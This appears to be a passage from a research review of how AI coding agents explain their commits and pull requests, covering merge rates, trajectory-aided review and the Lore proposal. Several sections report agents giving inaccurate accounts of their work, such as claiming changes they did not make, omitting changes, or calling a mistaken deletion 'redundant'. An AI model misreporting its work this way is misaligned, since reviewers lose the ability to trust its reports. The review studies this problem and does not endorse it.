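Codex explained its commits least often and had the highest merge rate. Its 32% slightly overstates how often it explained them, because the figure gives every type of task equal weight. The shares were 19% for features and 22% for bug fixes, which together made up most of its work.

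This doesn't show that explanations are useless, because many of the people who merged Codex's pull requests are unlikely to have read the messages. Half of the pull requests were resolved within about a minute, and 98.2% received no review comments.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* similarly found little connection between message quality and acceptance. In the 2026 study, 70.4% of 2,823 commit messages described both what changed and why. Pull requests with poorer messages had a slightly higher acceptance rate, 58.0%. Both studies checked whether a message gave a reason, but neither checked whether the reason was true.

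Claude Code and Copilot wrote long pull request descriptions, Cursor's were unusually polite, and only Codex often used headings and lists. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues associate more structured descriptions with faster reviews, but acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could be the reason. Because Codex supplied most of the structure, it's also hard to separate the effect of headings from that of Codex's other traits. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Across 40,214 pull requests by people and agents, characteristics of the submitter had the most influence on whether a pull request was merged.

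### Descriptions that don't match the code

Gong and colleagues scored each description on three simple signs: whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this measure, 406 of 23,247 descriptions (1.7%) clearly didn't match the change. The true share is probably higher, because the score missed nearly half of the mismatches in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

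Among 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or otherwise incomplete.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap. It produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Some of Copilot's mismatched pull requests may have been abandoned attempts with nothing to merge, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

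*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It used language models to measure how similar descriptions were to their diffs, and agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's. But similarity mostly shows that the text and the code are about the same thing, so a message that wrongly describes deleted code as unnecessary could score very well.

Commit messages matched their patches much less closely in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), which examined 277 commits that adapted agents' skills. The average message covered 63.4% of the kinds of change in the patch, and 59.8% of the kinds that messages mentioned weren't in the patch.

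### Rejections without a reason

Maintainers often reject pull requests without saying why, so it is hard to tell how often a poor explanation is the cause. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 353 rejected agent pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) and found no visible reason for 117 of the rejections (33.1%). In 35.7%, the agent had clearly failed, for example by breaking tests, and 31.2% had a procedural reason such as duplicated work.

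In the earlier Claude Code sample, 64% of rejections had no explanation. Peralta and colleagues tried to exclude pull requests without human comments, which may be why their figure is lower.

In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% said a vague or generic AI-written description makes them more likely to postpone or skip a review. Respondents chose this reason more often than any other, including missing tests and very large changes.

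### Giving reviewers the working record

An agent's working record, or trajectory, contains the user's request, the agent's messages, its commands and their results, including failed attempts that never reach the diff. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this record helps agent reviewers find problems.

Three combinations of model and agent program each attempted the same 113 programming tasks, producing 339 patches. A language model compared these patches with reference solutions and wrote 882 comments about problems in them. The researchers checked this method on 100 pull requests by people, where it recovered 81% of the human reviewers' comments. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the agents' patches in two review programs, with and without the working record.

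| What the reviewer received with the code | Known problems found | Problems behind failed tasks found | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diff only | 23.0% | 22.9% | $0.36–0.56 |
| The full record | 25.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Only the messages from the record | 29.0% | 30.8% | $0.45–0.60 |
| The full record, selecting useful evidence first | 27.8% | 31.7% | $0.60–0.91 |
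| The full record, turning it into questions with sources first | 30.4% | 40.4% | $1.13–2.06 |
| The full record, but only after examining the code | 27.1% | 32.5% | $0.71–1.06 |

The full record helped in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review program. Reviewers opened only about 10% of its text, which may be why the much shorter messages worked better. The large gain on failed tasks is less certain than it looks, because it is based on only 51 comments.

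Some of the improvement may come from the user's request, which is part of the record. Reviewers with only the diff didn't get a separate description of the task, so they had to work out what the code was supposed to do. A fairer comparison would give everyone the request. The researchers also didn't measure how many comments were wrong. But the reviewers with the agent's messages didn't find more problems simply by commenting more, since they made 1,890 comments in total, against 1,945 for those with only the diff.

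A false explanation can still help a reviewer by giving them a specific claim to test. In one case, an agent adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts data into typed objects, wrote that its new code would still call the conversion functions that users had registered. The reviewer tested this with a registered function that always returned an object containing 999. The new code returned 1, so it had ignored the function and the agent's claim was false.

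### Lore

A full record is too long for most people to read, so Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes putting the important parts in the commit message. Lore uses Git trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a message that programs can search. For the timeout commit, they might be:

```
Constraint: Users on slow connections need more than 10 seconds
Rejected: Limit in cli.py | scripts that import client.py would miss it
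Directive: Keep the limit in client.py
Tested: Server that never answers
Not-tested: Server that stops halfway through a reply
```

Other trailers record the author's confidence, how much of the program the change could affect, how easily someone can undo it, and related commits. All are optional. Before editing a file, an agent would run `lore context` to collect the earlier decisions about it. Another command would list constraints that may be out of date.

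Stetsenko argues that explaining a change in its commit message takes little extra work, because an agent already has the information when it commits. That is true when an agent commits its own work, but a tool that splits someone else's patch doesn't have that information.

Lore has no experimental support yet. Stetsenko proposes a six-month trial in which one team uses Lore and another uses ordinary structured messages on the same project. With only one team using each format, differences between the teams could easily hide Lore's effect.

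Stetsenko also considers it an advantage that a message stays permanently attached to its commit. But squash merging and rebasing replace commits, so a team would have to make sure the trailers survive. Mistakes are also preserved, and a later agent may follow a wrong `Directive` line. Stetsenko concedes that Lore makes messages easier to audit but doesn't make them trustworthy.

### One message that helped and one that misled

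Jiang and colleagues found examples of both helpful and misleading commit messages when agents repaired bugs using RucTangle's split histories. The helpful message concerned pydantic-xml, a Python library that reads XML files. An agent had added a call to `consume()`, which marks part of a file as processed so that the library doesn't report it as unexpected input. The call also erases that part's contents, and the agent had put it before the code that reads them.

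In one attempt without the history, Qwen3-Coder-Next removed the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. In an attempt with the history, it read in the commit message why the call was there and moved it after the code that reads the contents. All the tests then passed. The code's documentation also explained the call, and Qwen had identified its purpose in the first attempt but removed the call anyway. The message may have helped by presenting that purpose as something the repair had to preserve.

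RucTangle generated a misleading message for a change to poethepoet, a tool for running project tasks. The change deleted line-break code, which made eight tests fail. In the message, RucTangle described the line breaks as "redundant" and claimed that "callers already handle line breaks".

Qwen found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, which was the right repair. Each time, it went back to the message and considered whether to change the tests instead. It also kept recounting the line breaks, and it ran out of steps without editing anything. In a second attempt with the same message, it expressed similar doubts but restored the code, ran the tests, and fixed all eight.

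These cases show that a message can influence a repair, but not how often it does. The researchers chose them from patches where the results differed with and without a history, and they didn't vary message quality independently.

### Checking an inferred reason

DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote RucTangle's commit messages for patches that other models had written. It could read the edits and the project's code, but it had no record of why the original agent deleted the line breaks, so it could only infer the purpose. "Redundant" was a plausible guess, because programmers often delete code that is no longer needed. But the deletion was a mistake, and the message made it look like a deliberate improvement.

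A message inferred from the diff also can't serve as an independent check on the code. If h2 sets the limit to 30000, a programmer who meant 30 seconds will probably write "30 seconds", and the reviewer can notice that the message and the code differ. A model that sees only the diff may write "30,000 seconds" or assume the unit is milliseconds, and its message will then agree with the faulty code.

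Some claims are easy to check. An agent can read the callers to see whether they add line breaks. It can also run the eight tests on the versions just before and just after the commit. If they pass before it and fail after it, the program's expected output depended on the deleted code. A deliberate change in behaviour can also make old tests fail, so the agent then has to check whether anyone asked for the new behaviour. Passing tests prove little if none of them covers the behaviour that changed.

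To confirm why a change was made, the writer needs the user's request, an issue report, a review discussion or the working record, because the diff and tests can't show this. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) describes a method that finds sentences in such sources that support each part of the reason, then summarises them, so a reader can trace each part of the summary to its evidence. If there is no evidence, it would be safer to describe only the edit or to label the reason as a guess. Jiang and colleagues also recommend keeping explanations distinguishable from observed edits and test results.

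### Whether people are misled too

No published experiment seems to have given human reviewers a false commit message and counted the bugs they missed. The closest evidence is about anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to shift towards information they saw first. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants saw a made-up score for how understandable some code was, and the score strongly affected their own ratings. But rating code as easy to understand is different from overlooking a bug in it.

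Information about the author can also affect a review. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a study in which participants were more likely to reject the same pull request if its stated author was a woman or an automated repair program than if it was a man. This suggests reviewers don't judge the code alone, though it doesn't show that they believe false explanations.

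Reviewers may be more suspicious of agents' claims than Qwen was of the message about line breaks. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners whether they would accept a refactoring that supposedly changed no behaviour, without further explanation, if it passed the automatic tests. For a person's refactoring, 52.3% said they were likely or very likely to accept it, compared with 19.7% for an AI's. The true difference may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation. Many respondents also said they now run AI-written changes themselves or examine the tests more closely, although a reviewer who merges a pull request within a minute or two has little time to do either.
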